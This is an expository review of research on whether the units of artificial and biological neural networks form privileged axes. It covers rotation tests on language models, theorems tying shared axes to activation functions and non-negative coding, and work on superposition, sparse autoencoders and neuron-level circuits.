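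Outliers could create a gap without any shared tuning. If one unit varies far more than the rest, a random rotation mixes it into every new unit. All the rotated tuning curves then resemble that one unit, and the information in the others becomes hard to match. De Varda and colleagues saw a similar problem in most of the models, where the first token and some final tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others. These tokens inflated the results, so they were left out. The researchers also put all units on the same scale, which removes the problem if done before the rotation. Repeating the test without the outlier coordinates would be a further safeguard.

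The choice to ignore signs matters less. Signed matching weakened only one result, which De Varda and colleagues traced to GPT-2 XL. The later layers of that model have a shared direction on which all units load with the same sign.

Best-partner matching can pair many target units with the same unit, so a few unusually informative units could produce the whole advantage of the native axes. One-to-one or soft matching would show whether the agreement extends to most units.

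### What "partially canonical" means

De Varda and colleagues call the axes of language models partially canonical because, in essentially every comparison, the native axes score higher than a random rotation but lower than the best one. Arbitrary axes would score the same as a random rotation, and fully canonical axes would score as high as the best rotation. "Partially" describes an average and does not mean that the axes are halfway to the best ones. The same label could apply to a model in which a few units have close counterparts or to one in which every unit is slightly aligned with a shared feature.

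It also doesn't mean that each unit has one meaning, or that a model needs these axes to work well. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained with rotations suggest that models don't need them, at least in the residual stream at small scale. For interpretability, de Varda and colleagues conclude that single units carry some information that rotation-invariant methods miss, but that most of the relevant structure is not aligned with the axes.

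Their tentative explanation for the shared axes is that Adam separately scales the weights that determine how much each hidden unit in a block contributes to each coordinate of the stream. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few hidden units, it may have similar tuning to them, and if those hidden units recur across models, the coordinate will too. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink in models trained with OrthoAdam or SOAP. The experiments with those optimisers measured outliers, so they don't yet show whether it does.

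### Why might language differ from vision?

In convolutional networks and perceptual cortex, the native axes come much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more reuse of axes, because the same vector has to carry word forms, grammar, meaning and the state of a longer argument. Giving each feature its own axis would reduce interference but use up the available space, so a model may end up with a compromise. They point to similar mixing in the brain, where the same language regions handle both word meanings and syntax.

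A simpler explanation is that the two studies looked at different parts of a network. Convolutional networks apply an activation function to each unit, which favours the native axes from the start, while the residual stream has no such function. The vision transformers fit this explanation better than the one about language, because they process images and still showed no detectable preference in their residual streams. Running the same test on the residual streams of vision and language transformers would help to distinguish the two explanations.

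## Why would a network prefer some axes over others?

The main argument for ignoring axes concerns the next layer of the network. A layer passes on its activations through a matrix of weights, and suitable weights can undo any invertible linear map of those activations. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states this as a proposition. If h is the layer's activation vector and W is the next weight matrix, then for any invertible matrix D

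(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh.

Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ therefore changes the coordinates but not the output. Rotating a language model's residual stream is a special case, with the compensating change made in every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

Cain inserted such a matrix just before the final classifier of two trained networks and adjusted the classifier's weights to compensate, so every prediction stayed the same but the geometry changed. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, an image typically kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

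These changes come from the stretching in D, because a pure rotation preserves cosines. They are also a problem for the argument that absorption justifies rotation-invariant metrics. If absorption makes the axes arbitrary, it also makes distances and angles arbitrary, so CKA, RSA and the Procrustes distance would be no better justified than soft matching. Only measures that ignore every invertible map, such as CCA, would avoid this problem, and Kornblith and colleagues found those measures too permissive.

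### Rotating before or after the activation function

The absorption argument is correct for a network without activation functions. Such a network multiplies its weight matrices together, and inserting a rotation and its inverse between two of them leaves the product unchanged.

It is also correct for a rotation that comes after an activation function, as in Cain's experiments. But an ordinary layer usually can't produce the rotated activations. For example, the activation function ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a layer that ends in ReLU never outputs a negative number, while a rotated version of its output generally contains some. The next layer could use the rotated activations, but the same architecture could not learn to produce them, however long it was trained.

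A rotation R that comes before the activation function φ is different. To absorb it, the next layer would need a matrix B that satisfies

φ(Rz) = Bφ(z)

for every input z. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which invertible matrices R allow this. For ReLU, as Klabunde and colleagues summarise the result, they are the reorderings of the units, combined with a positive rescaling of each unit. The only rotations among them are the reorderings. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions, also allow nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

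The soft matching correlation score is unaffected by almost exactly these changes, since it does not depend on the order of the units and puts all tuning curves on the same scale. If a measure should treat two representations as equivalent when the next layer can compute the same things from either, it should be sensitive to the axes of a ReLU layer's inputs.

### The bars example after ReLU

In the earlier bars example, a 45-degree rotation turned a horizontal and a vertical detector into a difference signal and a total signal. Applying ReLU to both versions gives:

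| Stimulus | Original axes, after ReLU | Rotated axes, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A: horizontal bar | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B: vertical bar | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| C: blank | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| D: both bars | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

ReLU has no effect on the original responses because none of them is negative. After the rotation, it changes only B, whose first coordinate goes from −0.71 to 0.

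Before ReLU, the four points are the corners of a square in either set of axes, so A + B = C + D. Every affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) preserves this relation. After ReLU, the rotated responses no longer satisfy it, because A + B is (0.71, 1.41) and C + D is (0, 1.41). So no affine map can turn the rotated responses back into the original ones.

B now lies exactly halfway between C and D, so whatever weights the next layer has, its input for a vertical bar (B) will be halfway between its inputs for a blank screen (C) and for both bars (D). It can't form a weighted sum that equals 1 when a horizontal bar is present and 0 otherwise, since that sum would have to be 0 for B and C but 1 for D. It can still count the bars, because the second unit already does.

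The failure depends on ReLU setting negative responses to zero. If the rotated layer added a constant of 0.71 to its first unit, none of the four responses would be negative, ReLU would change nothing, and the next weights could undo the rotation. An activation function therefore makes axes matter only where responses to the stimuli cross its threshold.

This explains why a trained network may not compute the same function if it is rotated at that point. Whether further training could restore the function is a separate question. It doesn't explain why two separately trained networks would end up with the same axes, because many different sets of units might solve the task equally well.

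### When two networks must share axes

In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi start from the principle that hard tasks have few good solutions. They try to prove that, under certain conditions, there is essentially only one choice of axes.

They compare two networks, A and B, at the point just before an activation function. Let z be the vector of inputs to network A's activation function. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map E turns z into the corresponding vector of network B for every stimulus, without collapsing different vectors into one. They are strongly aligned if the units also match one by one, so that each unit j of A has its own partner i in B with

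(Ez)ᵢ = αzⱼ

for some non-zero number α. With ReLU, α can be negative, so two units that respond in exactly opposite ways still count as partners.

A ReLU unit counts as "used" if its input is above zero for some stimuli and below zero for others, and the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. A unit whose input never crosses zero is either always silent or always linear, so a linear step could replace it. Yamins and Nayebi measure how hard a task is for the layer by m(ε), the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given design can bring its error on the task down to ε.

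Suppose that A reaches error ε and that the two networks are exactly weakly aligned both at this layer and at the next. Then every used axis of A matches a different axis of B, and

share of A's axes with a match ≥ m(ε)/d,

where d is the number of units in A's layer. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task can't be done with fewer than 600 used ones, at least 60% of the axes must match.

The proof depends on the kink in ReLU at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. As a function of z, the next layer's inputs are made of flat pieces that meet in creases, and the crease for unit j lies where zⱼ = 0. An affine map can tilt and stretch the pieces, but it can't remove a crease or add one. Since an affine map connects the two networks at the next layer, the crease for each used unit of A must coincide with the crease for some unit of B. Two affine functions that are zero on the same flat surface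 are multiples of each other, so each used unit of A matches a unit of B up to a constant factor.

In the bars example, the original units have creases where the horizontal or vertical signal is zero. The rotated difference unit has its crease where the two signals are equal. These are different lines, so no linear map can match the two networks' responses at the next layer as long as the stimuli cross them. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar theorem for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that has a ridge of curvature instead of a crease.

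### Approximate agreement and "zippering"

Real networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the affine fits at the layer and at the next one, and let ‖W‖ be the size of network B's weights between them. For any required closeness of match below perfection,

share of axes that match closely ≥ m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)²/(κ²d),

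where κ is a positive constant that depends on the required closeness and on the family of networks under comparison. As the fits improve, the subtracted term shrinks to nothing. But the proof shows that κ is positive by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it is zero, which gives no idea of its size. If κ is tiny, the bound is negative for any realistic fit and guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi leave the calculation of such constants to future work.

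Both theorems assume linear agreement at two adjacent layers. To explain where it comes from, Yamins and Nayebi start from a pattern that Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues reported in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025). They compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different random starting weights. Just before each activation function, a linear map from one network predicts the other fairly well. Just after it, the prediction is much worse, and before the next activation function it is good again, so the scores zigzag with depth.

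The "zippering" theorem applies this backwards, starting from the output. If two networks agree linearly at their last layer, and every layer is minimal (roughly, no unit duplicates what others do), then the networks are strongly aligned at all the earlier layers that meet the condition. The exceptions have measure zero, so weights picked at random from a continuous distribution would almost never hit one. Training doesn't pick weights at random, though. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour the exceptions, but they have not ruled it out.

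The approximate version weakens quickly toward earlier layers. Each step back multiplies the bound on the squared error by L², where L limits how much a layer can magnify a mismatch. If L were 2 in each of five layers, the bound would grow about a thousandfold. Two classifiers whose final outputs agree well might therefore have no guaranteed agreement in their early layers, yet Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla found the closest matches there. The bound doesn't predict that pattern, so something else, such as the simple statistics of images, probably contributes to it.

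The proofs also need more checking than usual. They fill a very long appendix, and Yamins and Nayebi credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with several of the key ideas in the zippering part, though they say they verified all the final proofs themselves.

### Do real networks meet the conditions?

Minimality is the most doubtful premise, because researchers usually train networks with far more weights than the task needs. Yamins and Nayebi reply that m(ε) should be compared with the width of a layer, not the total number of weights, and that a network may have many redundant weights while using most of its axes. They point out that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful.

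That suggests some of the extra units are useful, but not that most are. Brown and colleagues made ResNet20 up to 32 times wider. The widest network could reach the same error as the ordinary one by leaving its extra units unused. For that error, m(ε) is therefore no larger than the ordinary width, and the theorem guarantees matches for at most one axis in 32, about 3%. A lower error might require more axes, and the actual share could be much higher than the guaranteed one, because under exact alignment every used axis has a match whether or not the task requires it. Still, the guarantee covers a smaller share of axes as networks get wider, unless the number the task requires grows at the same rate. The results of Dravid and colleagues suggest that it doesn't, since the number of units shared across vision models grew more slowly than the total number of units.

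In the theory, a task is "hard" for a layer if it requires many of the layer's axes, so the conclusion that hard tasks cause privileged axes is partly built into the definition. A task can be difficult in the everyday sense and still need few axes at a particular layer. Nobody has yet measured m(ε) for image classification or language modelling. Yamins and Nayebi propose to estimate it by narrowing a layer or removing units until performance falls, which would make the premise testable.

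Linear agreement in real networks is also far from exact, and researchers can overestimate it. The theorems assume that the activations cover a continuous region. With at least as many units as stimuli, a regression can often fit perfectly regardless of the axes, so the agreement has to hold on stimuli not used in the fit.

Evidence from mouse recordings is mixed. Thobani and colleagues tested several ways of predicting one mouse's neurons from another's in the same brain area. Soft matching predicted worst, linear regression did substantially better, and a transform that also allows for an activation function did best. This last result fits the idea that the responses of two brains are linearly related before a nonlinearity acts on them. But if single neurons had close counterparts across mice, soft matching should have done well too. The researchers recorded only a sample of each mouse's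 neurons, so many counterparts may have been missing from the data. That explanation is less convincing for artificial networks, where soft matching also came last in their comparison.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that researchers should stop looking for the right metric, because on hard tasks, networks that agree by a loose measure will also agree by a strict one. This conclusion is premature for today's networks. In the deeper layers of ResNets, even matched units often correlate only weakly, and researchers who choose different metrics will reach different conclusions about how alike two networks are.

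The theory explains why results from transformers depend on which part of the network is measured. Its theorems cover the hidden units inside each block and whole attention heads, but not the residual stream, where linear agreement can spread through the network without fixing any axes. The small preference that de Varda and colleagues measured there must have another source, such as the Adam optimiser.

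### Scores from two adjacent layers

The theorem implies that a rotation-invariant metric can give information about the axes when it is applied to two adjacent layers, because a mismatch of axes at the first layer distorts the geometry at the second. A score from a single layer, taken before the activation function, gives no information about the axes.

In the bars example, CKA between the original and rotated responses is 1 before ReLU and 0.83 after. A linear regression from the rotated responses after ReLU also recovers 83% of the variance of the original ones. Computing CKA at both points would therefore give evidence that the axes differ, even though CKA itself ignores rotations. Near-perfect scores at both points would be evidence that the used axes agree. Yamins and Nayebi show that near-perfect CKA implies near-perfect linear agreement, so it can replace weak alignment in their theorems.

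Lower scores are harder to interpret, because two networks with the same axes and the same function can have different geometry. Suppose we copy the horizontal detector, so that the layer has three units, and halve the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. The next layer receives the same input as before. But the distance between a horizontal bar and a blank screen rises from 1 to 1.41, while the distance between a vertical bar and a blank screen stays at 1.

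Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that a broad class of such changes consists of three operations: adding, duplicating and scaling features. They separate a network's geometry into an essential part and an auxiliary part that these operations can alter freely, and find that the operations can alter the geometry more when the network has more surplus units. In a network with many redundant units, the set of distinct axes may therefore be better determined than the distances, which would reverse the usual assumption that geometry is more robust than tuning.

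Soft matching has the same problem. It compares the proportions in which tuning curves occur, so it would lower the score of the network with the copied detector, whereas identical axes count only once in the theorem. Matching each unit with its best partner comes closer to what Yamins and Nayebi prove, especially if one ignores the sign of the correlation.

### Why non-negative activity can fix the axes

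Neurons can't fire at negative rates, and this alone can be enough to single out one set of axes. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, work this out for an idealised population that has to carry certain information as cheaply as possible. If z is the population's response to a stimulus and y is what a later stage must be able to read from it, the population minimises

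average of ‖z‖² + λ‖W‖², subject to Wz = y and z ≥ 0.

The two penalties represent the energy used for firing and for connections, and λ sets their relative weight. Both are sums of squares, so rotating z and adjusting W to match changes neither. (The earlier argument about wiring depended on the number of connections, which a rotation can change.) Without the requirement that z ≥ 0, every rotation of the best code would be equally good.

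Dorrell and colleagues show that this problem is convex when the unknown is the table of dot products between responses, provided there are more neurons than stimuli. Convexity means that a search cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. Any two sets of tuning curves that produce the best table are rotations of each other, so the number of such sets depends on which rotations keep every response non-negative.

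The responses of two neurons are points in the quadrant where both coordinates are zero or more. In the bars example, the horizontal bar gives (1, 0) and the vertical bar gives (0, 1), so there are points on both edges of the quadrant. Rotating the points in either direction pushes one of these two outside. The only other code in the quadrant with the same geometry swaps the two neurons.

Dorrell and colleagues illustrate the same thing with two neurons that resemble place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. If the two preferred places are far enough apart, the tuning curves are unique. If the curves overlap too much, a rotation can turn them into two different tuning curves with the same dot products. For example, suppose the responses range from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1), so that neither neuron is ever silent while the other fires. The responses then stay more than 26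 degrees away from both axes. Rotating them by 20 degrees gives responses from about (1.11, 0.13) to (0.81, 0.77), which are still positive. The rotation changes the tuning curves but preserves the total energy and the geometry.

For larger populations, the theorem uses an ellipsoid centred on the average response. It extends along each neuron's axis by exactly that neuron's average rate, so it just touches the boundary where the neuron is silent. If the smallest convex shape around all the responses contains such an ellipsoid, and a further technical condition holds, the only rotations that keep activity non-negative are reorderings of the neurons. Roughly, the responses must fill out the corners of the available space, which happens when the neurons' tuning curves are different enough from each other. The condition is sufficient, and Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that it is also necessary.

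They apply the test to grid cells, which fire at the points of a regular lattice as an animal moves around. Grid cells come in modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Two hypothetical cells from different modules pass the test unless the frequency of one lattice is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. The frequencies of real modules don't have such ratios, which would explain why each module has its own cells instead of sharing them with other modules.

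The same framework can also favour mixed units. Dorrell and colleagues study a related model in which a network must reconstruct inputs that blend several sources, and they give an exact condition for each unit to carry at most one source. The condition depends on how the sources vary together and how the inputs combine them. If two sources rarely take extreme values independently, it can be more efficient for single units to respond to both. A network's preferred axes may therefore depend on the statistics of its inputs as much as on its architecture.

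Their analysis of the retina gives an especially precise prediction. Some retinal neurons respond to increases in a signal (ON cells) and others to decreases (OFF cells). For a single variable I, the model predicts that the population should use only one type once

P(I = 0) > (average of I)² / (average of I²).

If I is zero some of the time and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, this condition holds when I is zero more than 43% of the time. Below that, splitting the variable between ON and OFF cells uses less energy. Two systems that encode the same variable could therefore have different tuning curves just because the variable is rarer in one system's surroundings.

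The uniqueness theorem applies to any non-negative code, optimal or not, so it can also be used to compare networks. If two ReLU layers of equal width have identical geometry after the activation function, and one of them passes the ellipsoid test, their units must match up to reordering. In this case, a perfect rotation-invariant score is enough to show that the layers have the same axes. But the theorem requires the dot products to be identical, so it doesn't apply to a score of 0.9.

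Redundancy is again an obstacle, because replacing two neurons that share a tuning curve with one silent neuron and one that responds 1.41 times as strongly leaves every dot product unchanged. The model also assumes that the system has reached the optimum, that energy penalties are sums of squares, and that neurons outnumber the stimuli. Brains and trained networks satisfy these assumptions only loosely, if at all. Dorrell and colleagues note that conditions of this type are often computationally intractable to verify, so checking this one on real recordings would also be difficult.

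### Changing which directions are special

These theories predict that the special axes come from the point where a network treats its coordinates separately. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, George Bird tested this by changing the activation function's directions and leaving the units alone. He replaced the usual tanh, which acts on each unit separately, with a version that acts along any chosen set of directions b₁, b₂ and so on. For directions at right angles to each other, it is

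σ(x) = tanh(x·b₁)b₁ + tanh(x·b₂)b₂ + …

If the chosen directions are the unit axes, this is ordinary tanh. Otherwise, the function singles out directions that no individual unit represents.

Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs. To find where the compressed activations gathered, he swept a narrow cone, the "spotlight", through planes spanned by pairs of the activation function's special directions and measured the share of activation vectors inside it (in a typical result, the cone reached about 26 degrees to either side). After training, this share rose and fell in step with those directions. The pattern was absent before training and when he swept the cone through random planes. When he used the planes of the units themselves, he found only a small, isolated peak.

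The design rules out several other explanations. Bird used gradient descent with momentum, which, unlike Adam, has no preferred axes, and he chose random starting weights that favour no direction. In the simplest networks, there was no activation function before the compressed layer to squeeze the activations towards its own directions, so the learned weights must have moved them there. This is good causal evidence that units are special because activation functions usually act on them one at a time.

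However, the activations didn't always gather on the special directions. When Bird used one more direction than units and spread the directions evenly, the activations gathered between the directions in small networks and on them in large ones. With four times as many directions as units, the results also varied between networks. The activation function therefore determines which directions stand out, but not how a network will use them. Bird suggests that positions between the axes might let a layer hold more distinct patterns, but with more interference. He did not test this.

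The experiments also measured where activations cluster within one network, not whether two networks put the same information on the same axis. To test that, one could train two networks with the same rotated activation function and run the rotation test on them. If activation functions cause shared axes, the matching score should peak in the activation function's directions rather than the units' own.

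## Are single units easier to interpret than other directions?

An activation function can make a layer's axes special without making them meaningful to a person, so researchers have to test separately whether units are easier to interpret than other directions. The two best-known early tests had opposite results.

### Two early tests

Researchers often explain a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned this practice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). From images not used in training, they picked those that most activated a single unit, then those that scored highest along a random direction (a random weighted sum of all the layer's units). The top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme, just as those for a unit did, both with handwritten digits and with ImageNet photographs. They concluded that single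 units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

*Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau and colleagues, used a fixed criterion instead of visual inspection to interpret units. People had labelled regions of a large set of images with concepts such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, Bau and colleagues measured how well the image regions where it was most active overlapped with each concept's labelled regions. A unit with enough overlap counted as a detector of that concept. They then gradually rotated a late layer of AlexNet, as Khosla and Williams later did for their matching scores. The further they rotated it, the fewer concepts had a detector, although the rotated layer held the same information.

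The difference in method could account for the disagreement. People easily find a theme in a handful of images, and Szegedy and colleagues did not measure how strong the themes were. The top few images can also make a direction look more coherent than it is. Suppose each image strongly activates only one of a layer's 256 units, and no response exceeds 1. A random direction gives each unit a random weight, and the largest weight is typically 10% to 15% above the next largest. If several images produce responses near 1 in the unit with the largest weight, they will fill the top of the ranking and look coherent. Images that activate other units appear only further down.

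Counting detectors also has weaknesses. A small drop in overlap can push a direction below the cutoff, so the count can exaggerate a modest change. The count can also miss a direction that tracks something not on the list of concepts. Still, Bau and colleagues applied the same criterion to both sets of axes, which makes theirs the better evidence that units are easier to interpret than random directions. Their comparison doesn't show whether other, carefully chosen directions would be easier to interpret than units.

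### Storing more features than there are units

One reason to expect better directions is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network. Its input x is a list of made-up features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h and tries to recover it:

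h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stores depends on how often the features occur. When they are always present, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

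This causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the outputs before the bias and ReLU are about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias b can remove the positive ones. Errors build up when several features are present at once, which rarely happens if the features are sparse. Without the ReLU at the output, interference always increases the loss by more than storing an extra feature reduces it, so the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

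Real layers have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. A layer with a few thousand units could therefore, in principle, represent many more features than it has units, with little interference between them.

Nothing in this version of the model favours the units, because h has no activation function and can rotate freely. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to h as well, giving it a privileged basis. They used ten features and five units, trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity, and examined the one with the lowest error:

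| How often each feature is present | What the five units respond to |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three units have one feature each, and the other two share three features |
| 5% to 8% | Every unit responds to several of eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature activates a pair of units |

In this model, a privileged basis gives one feature per unit only if features are common. If they are rare, every unit is polysemantic. But the axes are still special in the last row, because each feature involves only two units, whereas after a random rotation each would generally involve all five.

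This version is flawed because the ReLU on h doesn't help the network, so training will bypass it where possible, for example by learning biases that keep every unit positive. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the pattern carries over to real networks.

### Searching for better directions

If features lie in superposition, one could try to find their directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to do this. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers,

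f = ReLU(W(x − b₀) + b₁),

and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of f. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most entries at zero. The entries, called latents, are meant to correspond to single features.

This training objective doesn't depend on the native axes. Rotating x and the autoencoder's weights together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the number of active latents. So the objective doesn't assume that the learned directions will be the units, and it would be a finding if they were.

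People often find latents easier to interpret than units, but the method used to find latents has well-known problems. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reconstruction is never perfect, which leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. Latents can also split one feature into several narrower ones, or fail to respond to a general feature when a more specific latent responds instead, so they can be polysemantic themselves. Supervised methods often work better for applications such as steering a model's behaviour.

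Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried a simpler search. They used K-means to group images with similar population responses and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction or unit by the average pairwise similarity of the five images that activated it most. They measured similarity with a standard perceptual metric, itself based on a trained network, instead of using human judges.

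In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the K-means directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 units and the directions that a sparse autoencoder found. The advantage over units held even for images from the middle of each direction's activation range, so it did not depend on a few images with extreme activations. It was largest for colour similarity and smaller for category similarity.

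Klindt and colleagues also analysed recordings from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, recordings from 159 neurons in a macaque face area, and fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. In every case, the K-means directions were again more interpretable than the individual neurons or voxels. An earlier analysis of the face-area recordings had concluded that single neurons encode separate, meaningful properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues agree that single neurons sometimes do this, but found that directions combining several neurons did it better.

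There are reasons to treat these results cautiously. The similarity measure agreed reasonably well with human judges only in the early layers of a ResNet50, but it was applied to brain areas that include some of the highest in the visual system. In an untrained network, the directions were also more interpretable than the units. K-means may be partly responsible, since it groups images with similar responses, and images that look alike tend to produce similar responses even before training. The images that score highest along a direction through the centre of such a group will then tend to look alike, whether or not the network uses that direction for anything.

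Klindt and colleagues also report that directions transfer from one person's brain to another's better than voxels do. But they transferred directions by taking the groups of images found in the first person and averaging the second person's responses to each group, and they did not do this for voxels. A direction that combines many voxels is also less noisy than any one of them.

These results are consistent with *Network Dissection*, because units can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder than well-chosen ones. De Varda and colleagues found the same ranking for linguistic features in the residual stream.

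### Can a low matching score hide shared features?

Superposition can also lower unit-matching scores, and Longon and colleagues work out by how much when two networks mix the same features differently. Let Z be a matrix with a row for each stimulus and a column for each feature, and let the two response matrices be

X = ZA and Y = ZB,

where each column of A or B lists how much of every feature goes into one unit. If the features are uncorrelated and all tuning curves have length one, the correlation between a unit in X and a unit in Y is the dot product of their columns in A and B.

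A unit that responds to one feature therefore correlates at only 1/√3, or 0.58, with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others. With n features in the mixture, the correlation is 1/√n. Two units correlate at 0.5 if each mixes two features equally and they share one of them. So two networks can represent exactly the same features and still have a soft matching score well below 1.

Longon and colleagues also show that the agreement can be recovered in principle. The recovered features match with a score of 1 if few features are present at once, the mixing doesn't distort these sparse combinations much, and the unmixing method is perfect. This result assumes that the networks share all their features, so it can't show that real networks do.

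To test the idea, they trained pairs of toy networks from different starting weights on the same 64 features, with 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair mixed their shared features quite differently, and almost no unit had a match in the other network whose mixture correlated with its own above 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. Matching latents instead of units raised the soft matching score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the smallest networks could represent so few features that the two in a pair had not learned the same ones.

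The hidden units of these toy networks pass through a ReLU, so having an activation function was not enough to give two networks the same axes. This is consistent with the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi, which requires an affine map between the inputs to the two networks' activation functions. If one network compresses 64 features into 32 numbers and another compresses them into a different set of 32, such a map generally doesn't exist. Superposition may therefore be one reason the theorem's conditions fail in real networks.

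Longon and colleagues then studied pairs of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In ResNet50, matching latents instead of units raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it raised the score at both depths, more so in the deeper layer. They suggest that deeper layers have more complex and sparser features, which are more likely to be in superposition, and that elsewhere the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits.

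With linear regression, the gain depended on whether autoencoder latents replaced the units of one network or both. Latents from one network generally predicted the other network's units better than units did. But predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting units from units in every case except the largest toy network. Latents also improved the prediction of one person's high-level visual voxels, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer, with similar results for three other people.

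An autoencoder may also help for reasons unrelated to unmixing. It adds many nonlinear functions of the original units, and a regression can benefit from these regardless of what they represent. Longon and colleagues used autoencoders with random weights to control for the extra size and sparsity, but they acknowledge that trained autoencoders may construct new representations instead of recovering those the network uses. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so this can't be checked directly.

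Superposition also affects rotation-invariant metrics, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to unit matching. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for RSA, linear CKA and regression, and finds that superposition lowers all three scores, because they depend on how each network overlaps its features as well as on which features it has. For example, suppose two networks each project the same F uncorrelated features, with equal variance, onto their own random N-dimensional subspace, without any further stretching. Linear CKA between them is then about N/F, so with twice as many features as units it is about 0.5.

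It is also unclear how much real networks differ in the way they mix features. Longon and colleagues note that the axes shared by brains and vision networks need not be interpretable, so separately trained networks may learn similar mixtures.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, propose extracting features with sparse coding and separately using behavioural tasks to test whether people can make sense of them. Separating these steps is useful because a method could recover the features that two networks share without those features meaning anything to a person.

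### The case for MLP neurons

Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that a language model's own units are too tangled to study directly. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers reached this view partly because they studied the wrong units. Earlier comparisons treated the output coordinates of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of each transformer block, as the "neurons". The activation function applies to the MLP's hidden units, so it does not single out the output coordinates.

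Arora and colleagues compared these options by looking for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. The main behaviour they studied was the model's choice of a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, then left the highest-ranked units unchanged and set every other unit to its average activation. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb after this change, and complete if the preference disappears when the circuit's units are set to their averages instead.

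Circuits of hidden MLP units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar performance. With the usual estimate of each unit's effect, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents. A newer estimate, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for the given input, removed this difference. About 200 hidden units were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

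They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 important units. They used automatically generated descriptions to pick out 23 that fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for all groups but one. Weakening the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

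This is strong evidence that MLP units are a practical place to look for circuits, but a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The agreement task varies little except whether a noun is singular or plural, so a unit that also responds to many other things would appear to respond only to that difference. In the Dallas example, the researchers chose the 23 units because their descriptions were meaningful, so those units are little evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many units for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

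The comparison with autoencoders also depends on their quality, since better autoencoders might give smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues used one published set for Llama, trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of each block's components, and found supporting results with another set for Gemma 2. The study did not include randomly rotated hidden units, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the native axes themselves. The hundredfold difference between the hidden units and the output coordinates suggests that much of it does, but the two sets of coordinates also differ in number and in the information they carry.

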